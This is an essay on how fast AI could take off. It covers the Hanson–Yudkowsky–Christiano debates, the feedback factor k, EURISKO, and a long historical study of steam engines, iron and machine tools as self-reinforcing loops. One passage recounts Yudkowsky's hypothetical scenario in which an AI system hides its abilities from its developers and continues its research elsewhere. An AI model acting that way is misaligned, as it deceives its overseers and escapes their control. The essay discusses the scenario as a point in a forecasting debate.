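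In the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Shah compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast thanks to the mathematics in the physics courses. Someone tracking only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, but the student had been trying to learn physics. Ngo answered that AI researchers may also aim at the wrong things for long periods. They dismissed neural networks for years, and train systems on tasks that are easy to measure in the hope that the skills will generalise. He gave only a 30 percent chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement.

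Christiano's objection seems to me strong enough that the human case can't establish a fast takeoff by itself. The objection does less to rule one out, because the human leap is still evidence that some small changes have very large effects, and Shah agrees that they do. It remains unclear whether developers find weak forms of these changes early. Companies that sell AI have a strong incentive to look for them, but Ngo is right that they can only select for what they know how to measure.

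### Whether a claim of continuity can fail

Yudkowsky also complained that gradualists can always find something smooth after the fact. However sudden an invention is, someone can look back and point to earlier systems that led up to it. He compared this to claiming that a coin always comes up heads on "Heady" occasions, which are identified partly by checking how the coin landed.

The complaint has some force. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of a hyperbola that researchers chose because it fitted the earlier ships. Shah was sympathetic to a similar criticism of the curve AI Impacts used for radio. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of curve. People could call the 2020 language model GPT-3 a leap or a continuation of the trend, depending on what they measured. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers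 inside a model), ten times as many as the largest model of four months earlier, but its skill at predicting text was roughly what researchers had expected from its size.

Measuring jumps in years causes a further problem when a trend is already steep. The DeepMind paper estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would require one project to use about a million times as much computing power as the last. A project that used a thousand times as much might well change the world, but it would be only five years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts would not count it even as a moderate discontinuity.

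Gradualists and people who expect sudden jumps can both choose a measure that suits their view. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, an infinite jump relative to all previous progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases because otherwise nearly every new product would count as a jump. It argues that an important new ability would also affect some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is sensible, but a broad measure may change only after the ability has spread.

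The claim of continuity can still fail. The atomic bomb failed it by thousands of years, on a measure that people had cared about for centuries. What makes the claim hard to test is the freedom to choose the measure and the curve once the result is known. A fair test fixes the following in advance:

- the metric, which should be something developers are already trying to improve, with enough room at the top to register a large gain;
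- the period, and whether the forecast is per year or per unit of computing power and research effort;
- the trend, including the type of curve, its growth rate and the size of departure that would count as a jump.

For example, suppose the best model can do four-hour software tasks in January, and a forecaster expects this length to double every seven months. The forecast for the end of the year is about 13 hours. The forecaster also writes down that a jump means one model arriving two years ahead of the line, which at that date would be about 140 hours. If a model goes from 13 hours to 140 in a single release, the claim of continuity has failed. If ten models in a row each add a little and reach 140 hours by December, there was no jump, but the forecast growth rate was wrong and progress accelerated. (The numbers are again only an illustration.)

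Some existing claims come close to this standard. The DeepMind paper says that a model's score on a task almost never goes from chance level to above 90 percent in one step of scaling. It also cites work that predicted scores on broad sets of tests after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Errors that large could hide a fairly important change. In 2021 Christiano said publicly that he expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew. Someone could check this by applying one fixed measure to successive periods.

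Yudkowsky's view is harder to test in advance. His firmest prediction in 2008 was that progress would speed up once much faster minds took over the engineering, and nobody can check that until such minds exist.

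## Tools that improve tools

Some older technologies helped to improve themselves. Workshops used machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers now use computers to design faster computers. In 2008 Hanson could not recall any small group that had used tools this way to get far ahead of the rest of the world, and he asked why anyone should expect AI to be different. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts arguing about this question.

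### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

In Hanson's terms, one type of tool *aids* another if people use the first to improve the second. Aids can form a cycle, as when A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the cycle is short and the aids are strong, the tools in it may improve together very quickly. Hanson thinks such bursts usually end soon. He counts at most three in history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

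Hanson asked his readers to imagine being investors pitched by a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that aid one another. It will spend millions improving them, keep the main improvements secret, and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are far below everyone else's, it will enter most industries at once and more or less take over the world. The possible profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the chance was even that high.

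The nearest real case Robin Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better ones, and he led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

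Hanson thinks most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as big ideas, and that these insights accumulate among the many people who build and use the tools. A team with the right big ideas still has to wait for the small ones or find them all itself. He doesn't think Engelbart lacked a crucial idea, and doubts that traveling through time to see a modern computer would have helped him much.

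Engelbart's team ran out of money, so nobody knows what it would have done with another twenty years. But it had its tools for some years, and they don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. One would expect a real UberTool to show some sign of such gains early on.

### The share of progress made in-house

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of human thinking a computer could help with. Cutting and pasting is much better than retyping a page, but most of the work in writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the brain does in ways the writer can't observe. If Engelbart expected a 20 percent improvement because he overestimated tenfold how much of the work went into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent.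 Yudkowsky contrasted this with an imaginary mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click.

Hanson objected that an office worker with modern computer tools is surely far more than 10 percent more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky accepted this for many tasks, but only the part of the gain that goes into making better tools can sustain a feedback loop. A faster way to type invoices does little to help design the next computer.

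Engelbart's team also made only a small part of the technology it used and relied on outsiders for the rest, including chips and electricity. If a group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, and a new tool makes the group 50 percent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by 1 percent of 50 percent, or 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky thought a gain this small would go unnoticed, since companies and universities routinely create obstacles that reduce their own scientists' productivity by more than 10 percent.

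The same tool speeds up overall progress by 30 percent for a group that creates 60 percent of the progress it uses. After ten years, that group is three years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, while the first group, which creates 1 percent, is 18 days ahead. This assumes that both groups keep receiving everything outsiders discover. Each group's share also rises, from 60 to about 69 percent and from 1 to about 1.5 percent, because its own work now moves faster than everyone else's.

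Bostrom uses *crossover* to mean the point at which much of the effort to improve an AI comes from the AI itself. He expected a strong feedback loop to begin after that point, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to part of his book. AI had apparently not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research by August 2026, so people were probably still contributing more than half of the company's research progress.

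Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to have a high in-house share because its improvements would be hard to trade. Programs with different designs can't easily exchange what they have learned, and an AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI that works differently. Hanson replied that most technologies start out in many styles and later converge on common standards, which let improvements spread.

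Both were partly right. Most leading language models now use variants of the same basic design, as Hanson would have expected. But their developers keep many methods and trained models secret, so a laboratory's in-house share can still be high for software. The share is much lower for chips because other companies manufacture them.

### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky described all this with the factor $k$ from the Chicago reactor. For tools, $k$ is the further improvement that one unit of improvement leads to. If the first improvement is worth $g$, the total after $n$ rounds is

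$$g(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{n-1}).$$

The total approaches a ceiling of $g/(1-k)$ when $k$ is below 1, as the neutron count did, but has no ceiling when $k$ is 1 or more.

His example of a loop with a low $k$ is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and makes them run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can run it on its own code. The new version runs faster, but it applies the same optimizations as before, so repeating the process normally brings no further improvement.

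Suppose, though, that the compiler usually runs out of time before it has tried all its optimizations. A version that is 20 percent faster can try more of them, so the next version is 24 percent faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8 percent faster, and the gains approach a limit of 25 percent. Here $k$ is 0.2. The table adds two invented loops that start with the same 20 percent.

| Total gain after | k = 0.2 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.2 |
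|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 rounds | 24% | 38% | 44% |
| 3 rounds | 24.8% | 54% | 73% |
| 10 rounds | 25% | 130% | 519% |
| Ceiling | 25% | 200% | none |

A loop with a $k$ of 0.9 also stalls, but only after performance has tripled. Econlib (2013), in a post about the debate, argues that even creatures able to raise their own intelligence repeatedly would probably find each increase smaller than the last. Gains shrink this way in both of the table's loops with a ceiling, yet one loop gets eight times as far as the other. Shrinking gains can even add up without a ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows very slowly but eventually passes any number.

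The in-house share matters so much because $k$ is roughly proportional to it. Suppose a group's tools would give a $k$ of 1.5 if it made all of its own progress. If it makes only a share $s$, its $k$ is roughly $1.5s$. At 1 percent, the loop adds about 1.5 percent to the value of the first improvement. At 60 percent, $k$ is 0.9 and the loop multiplies the first improvement by ten. Above two thirds, $k$ exceeds 1 and the total improvement has no ceiling. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's position to a reactor in which only 1 percent of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction.

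A $k$ above 1 doesn't by itself make the growth rate rise. The Chicago reactor ran with a $k$ of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, shut it down. This was ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. For the growth rate to rise, the rounds must get shorter or each must multiply the gain by more than the last. Whether either happens depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

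### EURISKO

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI. EURISKO worked with rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of its rules proposed new rules, and others could modify any rule, including themselves. For instance, EURISKO moved on from investigating extreme cases to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat used it to design fleets for a war game called Traveller, and it became champion without having played a human before. He also used it to design computer chips.

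EURISKO then stalled. Its changes to its own rules led to too few further changes, even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules. Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO searched for new rules either blindly or by simple procedures, and that it lacked what he calls *insight*, general knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did for physics.

Lenat thought the bottleneck in AI was knowledge of the world, and he went on to build Cyc, an enormous store of everyday facts in a form a computer could use. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless and said he wouldn't fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

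Later AI partly supports both sides. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Today's leading models are built largely that way and can do far more than Cyc could. But they needed a vast amount of human writing, so Lenat was right that content mattered a great deal.

EURISKO and the compiler show that a program can modify itself, even quite deeply, without taking off. They are weaker evidence about an AI as capable as its makers. Both programs were much worse at programming than their programmers, so it isn't surprising that they soon ran out of improvements they could find.

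### A loop that the past lacked

Yudkowsky expects a break with history mainly because every earlier feedback loop relied on the same human brain. Evolution produced the brain, and people used it to develop methods such as science, used those methods to gain knowledge, and used the knowledge to build bridges and machines. Some of these results improved earlier steps in the process. Farming supported more people, some of whom could become full-time inventors, and science changed how people looked for knowledge. But the brain's wiring stayed roughly the same for the last ten thousand years. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would be using the results of this process to improve the intelligence that produces them.

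He explains the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who buys more bonds with it gets compound interest. In the first case, the total depends only on how much time has passed. In the second, the total determines how fast it grows. The general change is from

$$y = f(t) \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(y).$$

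If $f(t) = mt$, the first equation gives a straight line, while the second becomes $dy/dt = my$ and gives an exponential.

If $f$ is already exponential, the change is more drastic. Suppose, as Yudkowsky does, that chips double in speed for every 18 months of engineers' thinking. If the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design, they think twice as fast after the first doubling. The second doubling then takes nine months and the third takes four and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years.

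Yudkowsky contrasted engineers who run on computers with engineers who only use them. He suggested measuring the strength of a feedback loop by changing its output and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, the doubling time for chips might rise from 18 months to 19, and that with computers from ten years in the future, it might fall to 17. If the engineers ran on the chips, however, chips that were six doublings better would make progress 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky did not think this would happen, and physical limits would stop the acceleration well before it ran its course.

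Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had no clear line between a "tremendous" influence and a small one, and that his model left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. The Intel figures are guesses, and Yudkowsky said he would welcome corrections from someone at the company. But the test doesn't really need a line between large and small influences, because it measures how strong a loop is, not just whether one exists.

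### Stall or explode

Yudkowsky concluded from this that a process that feeds its improvements back into itself "should either flatline or FOOM" ("foom" is his word for an explosive takeoff). Either the improvements lead to too few further improvements and the process stops, or they lead to more and more. A gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

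He thought history made this even less likely. Evolution put roughly constant selection pressure on brains, and progress towards the human brain didn't slow down. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, so reaching it didn't take an exponential increase in resources. Human brains then stayed roughly the same while the technology they produced grew exponentially or faster. He argued that it would be odd for sharply diminishing returns to appear just when AI began improving itself. He drew only this qualitative conclusion, because he expected a real takeoff to have too many jumps and bottlenecks for the equations to predict its course.

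The keyhole is wider than he suggested. If $dy/dt = \sqrt{y}$, for instance, one solution is $y = t^2/4$, which never stops growing and never explodes. Curves that do explode can also take a long time to do so. If $y$ starts at 1 and $dy/dt = 0.1\,y^{1.1}$, growth begins at 10 percent a year and $y$ reaches infinity only after 100 years. After 20 years, $y$ is 9.3, compared with 7.4 for an ordinary exponential, and few historical records are good enough to distinguish the two. However, if an AI can do a year's worth of research in an hour, growth along even one of the gentler curves could go a long way before people had time to react.

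The choice between stalling and exploding also leaves out the people still working on the AI. If they produce an amount $H$ of progress each year and each unit leads to $k$ more, the total is about $H/(1-k)$, or twice their own contribution when $k$ is 0.5. With $k$ below 1, progress stops only if the people stop. So if $k$ rises slowly, progress speeds up gradually for a long time before the AI can sustain its own improvement. Yudkowsky did expect programmers to keep improving a young AI until it reached that point. For an abrupt takeoff, $k$ must rise from a low value to well above 1 in a short time.

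He was unusually specific about what would count against him. His analysis ruled out an AI that improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then got stuck. It also ruled out an AI that programmers pushed smoothly to that level and somewhat beyond without an explosion. He thought programmers might conceivably get an AI smoothly to average human ability, but he considered this less likely and said it would count against him "to some degree".

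Events since then have looked more like this less likely case. Developers have trained a series of models that have taken over a growing share of the research without causing an intelligence explosion. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this is modest evidence against his view. It doesn't test the two outcomes he ruled out, because people were still doing much of the research.

### New channels of growth, and the city

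Hanson's main objection was that earlier innovations had opened new channels of growth too. Many had let people deliberately change things they had previously just inherited, and each new channel had made the others more useful. He asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the architecture of the mind. He also pointed out that growth doesn't necessarily accelerate when the factors behind it reinforce one another in a loop, and that changes in the growth rate have been very rare.

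Yudkowsky accepted that one development often leads to another. In his account, farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing. But he insisted that inventing science is different from rewiring neurons. He thought extending the old trends past the start of such rewiring was like predicting how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere.

Hanson's objection shows that a new kind of feedback isn't enough to speed up growth, since there have been many kinds and growth rarely sped up. But it can't show that the next kind will be as mild as the others. Its effect depends on what held back growth before. If that was usually the speed and quality of human thought, an AI that improves both would matter more than writing did. Faster thinking would help much less if the main limit was usually the time needed to run experiments, build factories and find customers.

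In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010), Hanson made fun of the idea of a sudden leap in design. The land in and around New York, about 2,700 square miles, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. By his figures, that was more than a quarter of all land value in the developed world. The land is valuable mainly because of how people have organised the city, yet its layout dates from the age of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well.

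Hanson imagined that some brilliant people discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a far better city. Each improvement makes the city more attractive and the next improvement more profitable. The designers use the trillions they earn to develop a better theory, then build a war machine and enslave everyone else. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because cities work well mostly by "getting lots of details right". He thought minds were the same, with so many interdependent parts that nobody knows enough to redesign one all at once.

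Hanson defended the same view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He said that most innovation consists of many small things, and that a big idea usually needs many small complementary ones before it works. He added that most of the value of tools is in the more specialised ones. In a later book, quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, he says that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to the performance of AI systems in sixty years of research. He told AI Impacts that his mind could be changed by examples of single innovations with a large effect on a system's performance, or by evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

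The city analogy is a good argument against a takeoff that starts with a single brilliant insight, but a weaker one against a fast accumulation of small improvements. A planner can't make a thousand copies of New York, move a different street in each and keep the best one, but an AI developer can do something similar with a program. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky points out that humans have never had access to their own source code or been able to copy themselves and experiment on the copies. An AI that could do this might find Hanson's thousands of small insights itself.

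Small steps can add up faster than expected. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because he expected progress to come in small steps. In 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

### Whether the economy already contains the loop

Christiano objected in 2018 that the feedback Yudkowsky described isn't new. When the economy produces more, people can develop better technology, which raises productivity and increases output again. He thought this loop already made growth hyperbolic, and that AI that improves AI was just an important kind of better technology. It might make the improvement more local, but he saw no reason for it to change the shape of the growth curve. A reader answered that it would be strange if the gains from self-improvement exactly matched an existing curve. Christiano replied that it wouldn't be strange,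 because the dynamics were basically identical.

He also expected a weaker AI to improve itself before a stronger one did, but more slowly. When an AI set out to design better chips for itself, people with help from less general AI would already have been working hard on the same chips.

In 2021 Yudkowsky sketched how a takeoff could begin inside one company. An AI helps with a dozen of the company's smaller experiments. The next version works on itself and becomes substantially better at designing AI. The excited developers give it ten times as much computing power, and it builds a system with much more general abilities. That system hides its abilities from the developers and continues its research elsewhere. Each system has a weaker precursor, but no precursor has time to transform the economy. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility, meant to show that Christiano's conclusion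 doesn't follow from the existence of precursors.

Even if world output has grown hyperbolically, Christiano's point about the shape of the curve is less reassuring than it sounds, because the loop can run much faster in an AI laboratory than in the economy. One round in the economy can involve building factories and training a new generation of workers, while a new AI model can start helping with its successor within weeks. The time a hyperbola takes to reach infinity is inversely proportional to its growth constant. If the constant becomes twenty times as large, a process that had a hundred years left has five, even though the curve keeps its shape.

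## Steam engines, iron and machine tools as feedback loops

Hanson's cycles, in which one kind of tool helps to improve another, had clear physical counterparts in the Industrial Revolution. Steam engines drained coal mines, and ironworks used the coal to make parts for more engines. Mechanics used lathes to make better lathes. These loops lasted for more than a century, but better engines did not arrive at ever shorter intervals, and steam's contribution to British growth did not keep rising. We would expect both trends if such loops tend to run away.

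### Coal, iron and steam

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 let steam into a cylinder and then cooled it with a jet of cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so air pressure pushed a piston down, and a rocking beam turned this stroke into a pull on the rod of a mine pump. The engine burned a lot of fuel, but this hardly mattered at a coal mine, because fuel was cheap there and a drained mine produced more of it.

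*The Development of Steam Power Technology*, by Alessandro Nuvolari (2004), shows that British builders put up about 4 steam engines a year between 1710 and 1733, 11 a year over the next four decades, and 42 a year in the last quarter of the century.

Some of these engines helped to make iron. Ironmasters fuelled their furnaces with coke, which is made from coal, and blew air into them with waterwheels. During droughts, Newcomen engines assisted the wheels. The ironworks in turn made engines cheaper and larger. In the early 1720s Abraham Darby's works at Coalbrookdale began casting cylinders in iron instead of brass. Since air pressure is fixed, a more powerful engine needed a bigger piston, and a cylinder 41 percent wider gave twice the power.

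The link through rails came much later. Britain's first major railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by the early 1850s the country had about 7,000 miles of track, according to Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). Crafts estimates that railway productivity grew 3.5 percent a year between 1850 and 1870. At constant wages and fuel prices, that would halve the cost of moving a load in about 20 years. It is less clear how much cheaper the railways made coal, because Crafts doesn't give a separate figure for it and canals had already served towns such as Birmingham and Manchester.

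A loop of this kind can be weak even when every link is real. Suppose pumping makes up 10 percent of the cost of coal, and coal makes up half the cost of running an engine. An inventor cuts the cost of engine power by 20 percent. Coal then becomes 2 percent cheaper, which cuts the cost of engine power by about 1 percent more, and the next round adds only a twentieth of that. In Yudkowsky's terms, $k$ is the product of the cost shares around the loop:

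$$k = 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.05.$$

With these illustrative shares, the whole loop raises a 20 percent saving to about 21 percent. No input can make up more than the whole cost of a product, so a loop that works purely by making inputs cheaper can't have a $k$ above 1. To run away, it must also lead to new methods or economies of scale.

MacLeod and Nuvolari (2009), in *'Glorious Times'*, calculate a related figure from a table of what British industries bought from one another in 1841. An extra £1 of demand for metal goods, a category that included engines and machinery, raised output across the economy by £2.18, because metalworkers bought iron and coal from suppliers who in turn bought from others. This was the highest figure among the 17 industries in the table. It corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.54, a substantial feedback that dies away after a few rounds. The figure measures only orders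 and does not show whether they led anyone to build a better engine.

### How quickly engines became more efficient

Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton surveyed Newcomen engines around Newcastle and found an average duty of 5.59 million, which is less than 1 percent of the energy in the coal. He then built a small test engine, varied one part at a time, and used the results to design an engine that reached 9.45 million in 1772.

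James Watt made a larger saving by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. Newcomen's engine heated and cooled its cylinder on every stroke, which wasted most of the heat. Watt's early pumping engines reached a duty of 18 million, and his mature design reached 26 million. In 1792, two of his engines in Cornwall reached 32 and 35 million.

The next big advance was the Cornish engine, which Richard Trevithick first built in 1812. It used steam at higher pressure and closed the inlet valve early, sometimes after a tenth of the stroke. The steam in the cylinder then expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way, so each stroke used less steam.

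The table combines Smeaton's figures and the 1792 record with later figures from William Pole's *The Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). The doubling times are calculated assuming a constant growth rate within each period.

| Period | Average duty (millions) | Doubling time | Best duty (millions) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1770 to 1793 | 5.6 to 19.6 | 13 years | 9.5 to 35 | 11 years |
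| 1793 to 1821 | 19.6 to 28 | 54 years | 35 to 47 | 68 years |
| 1821 to 1844 | 28 to 50 | 27 years | 47 to 100 | 21 years |

The averages are not perfectly comparable, because the first covers Newcomen engines near Newcastle and the second covers 17 Watt engines in Cornwall, where a bushel of coal weighed about 12 percent more. Correcting for the weight would lengthen the first doubling time by only about a year.

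Before Smeaton, progress was much slower. If Newcomen's engine of 1712 had even half the average duty of 1769, efficiency took at least 57 years to double. Efficiency grew in a series of bursts rather than hyperbolically. Doublings came faster with Watt, then far more slowly, and then faster again with the Cornish engine, though not as fast as in Watt's time. After about 1846 Cornish engineers ran into diminishing returns, and from the 1850s the average duty slowly fell.

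Over a longer period, the pace looks roughly constant. Crafts reports that engines needed about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower before Watt, 12.5 with Watt's design, 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. (The paper gives these as yearly amounts, but they only make sense per hour.) Efficiency therefore improved fifteenfold from 1712 to 1907, doubling about every fifty years.

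### Why Cornwall moved ahead

Changes in the pace of innovation had a lot to do with how people organised the work. Watt's patent, which ran until 1800, covered every engine with a separate condenser and every engine in which steam pushed the piston. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, refused to license it to rivals with their own ideas. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) argues that this badly slowed innovation. But innovation did not speed up as soon as the patent ended. Cornish mine owners, no longer paying Watt's fees, neglected their engines for about a decade.

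In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, on each engine's design, operation and duty. Engineers could now see which designs worked best and copy them. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. A high published duty also helped engineers win their next commission. Trevithick did not patent his 1812 engine, and others soon built on it. Pole found the later improvements so gradual that it was hard to say who had made them.

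Patent records fit this account. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* finds that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 percent up to 1812 to 0.9 percent over the next forty years, when Cornish engineers led the field. Efficiency began to grow faster because people began to share what they knew, which can happen with or without a feedback loop in the machines.

Cornwall also had no coal. Shipping it from Wales was expensive, so mine owners were eager to use less. In the textile towns of northern England, where coal was cheap, Watt's low-pressure engine remained the usual choice until the late 1840s. Cheap coal therefore strengthened the coal and steam loop by encouraging people to install more engines, but also weakened it by giving them less reason to make engines more efficient. The most efficient designs came from Cornwall, where the lack of local coal broke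 the loop.

### Boring mills, lathes and screws

Newcomen's engine could work with a roughly made cylinder because a leather disc and a layer of water on top of the piston kept the air out. Watt's engine needed a closer fit because steam pushed its piston down, and sealing water would have evaporated and carried off heat. Watt thought of the separate condenser in 1765, but his first full-scale engines date from 1776.

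In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a much more accurate boring mill. Since the 1720s, ironworks had bored steam cylinders with machines modelled on those used for cannon. Wilkinson's design made cylinders that lost very little steam, and many histories treat it as essential to Watt's success. *The Development of Steam Power Technology* quotes the economist F. M. Scherer, who was more cautious. He pointed out that a few Watt engines ran without Wilkinson's cylinders, and thought Watt could have had moderate success without them, but not the efficiency or profits he achieved.

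Screw-making allowed a more direct feedback loop, in which mechanics could use one precise screw to make a more precise one. A screw-cutting lathe turns a metal bar while a master screw moves the cutting tool along it, so the new screw copies the master's thread. It also copies the master's errors and adds some of its own, so repeated copying would make screws worse unless the mechanic corrected the errors. One method is to use a long nut that grips many threads at once and moves by their average. If the nut grips 100 threads with independent errors, the random error falls to about a tenth. The mechanic can then use the better screw in a better lathe.

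This is a feedback loop, but in each round a person has to find the error and devise a way to remove it. There is no long record of accuracy like the duty figures, so it is hard to tell whether the rounds became shorter.

Machine tools also improved as toolmakers solved problems for their customers. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) describes how American industries with very different products came to rely on the same operations, such as turning, drilling and grinding metal. Rosenberg called this *technological convergence*. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to another. For example, locomotive makers adopted lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle hubs. Bicycles came out of sewing-machine factories, and many bicycle firms later made cars.

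In Britain, too, much of the inventing happened outside the firms that made machines. MacLeod and Nuvolari found that between 1780 and 1849 users took out 81 percent of the patents for lace machinery and 53 percent of those for papermaking machinery. No toolmaker produced more than a small share of the improvements it relied on. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, that kept each firm's own feedback loop weak, although the loop through the whole economy was much stronger.

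### What steam added to British growth

Crafts uses *growth accounting* to estimate how much steam contributed to the growth of output per worker in Britain. This method adds two effects. Workers produce more when they have more steam power, and the economy saves resources when steam power becomes cheaper.

In 1900 prices, a year's use of one horsepower cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Britain used about 9.7 million horsepower at the end of the period, so the saving came to £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, the saving added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Crafts made similar estimates for railways. The figures below are percentages per year.

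| Period | Growth in steam horsepower per worker | Fall in real cost of steam power | Growth added by stationary engines | Growth added by railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

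(Crafts assumed the zero for 1800 to 1830, because the evidence for those years conflicts.)

Steam's contribution rose nearly fortyfold in about a century, mainly because steam had begun as a tiny part of the economy. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital and supplied no more power than waterwheels did. The contribution also includes railways, which had not existed before. Steam power per worker grew by between 3.9 and 5.2 percent a year throughout, which is close to ordinary exponential growth. In a runaway loop, that growth rate would have kept rising, but it fell after 1870.

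At its peak, steam added only 0.38 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. At that rate, output per worker would take about 180 years to double. Crafts reports that computers and communications equipment added 0.68 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990, and about 1.8 points between 1996 and 2001. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts steam's greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

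These estimates leave out some indirect benefits. After 1860, for instance, new engines that ran more evenly may have made larger factories more productive. Crafts thinks such benefits were negligible before 1850 and more important afterwards, so including them would raise the total but leave the biggest gains in the second half of the century. Growth accounting also can't be used to work out how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have invested in other things. The estimates are still strong evidence against the idea that the steam loop drove explosive growth from the start.

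### What held the loops back

Physics set a ceiling on efficiency. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out what a perfect heat engine could achieve. If $T_1$ is the temperature of the heat source and $T_0$ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero, the greatest possible efficiency is

$$\frac{T_1 - T_0}{T_1}.$$

The temperatures of the steam and the condenser limit the share of heat that a steam engine can turn into work. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 16 percent. At the pressure of a typical Cornish boiler, steam is at about 141°C and the limit is 24 percent. The best Cornish engines of 1844 turned about 15 percent of the coal's energy into work, so their efficiency could not have doubled again at that pressure. Even an engine that turned all its heat into work would have been only seven doublings more efficient than the average engine of 1769.

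Engineers could raise the limit on efficiency by using hotter steam at higher pressure, but this required other parts to improve too. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower patented an engine that expanded steam in two cylinders, one after the other. The design saves fuel only above about 60 pounds per square inch, far more than boilers of the time could handle. A boiler for much higher pressures appeared in 1844. Two-cylinder engines became common in ships only from the 1850s, some seventy years after Hornblower's patent, because the technology they depended on had to improve first.

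People can also misjudge a ceiling. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, so he doubted the Cornish reports. By Pole's figures, the best engines had passed that mark in 1821.

The cost of building each engine was another bottleneck. A factory benefited from a better design only after its owner paid for a new engine or altered the old one. Crafts puts the price of steam power at £60 per horsepower in 1830 and £25 in 1870. At the 1870 price, doubling Britain's two million horsepower would have cost about £50 million. Engine parts were also hard to obtain at first, and until the early 1780s only four British ironworks could supply iron cylinders.

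The most important limit was probably skill. An engine could replace horses and waterwheels, but it could not design an engine, cast a cylinder or notice that a valve was closing too late. In 1728 Marten Triewald, a Swede who had built several engines in England, built one with an unusually large cylinder at a mine in Sweden. Its parts were badly proportioned and it kept breaking down, so the mine dismantled it six years later. Even an experienced builder could fail when the rules he had learned did not cover an engine of a new size.

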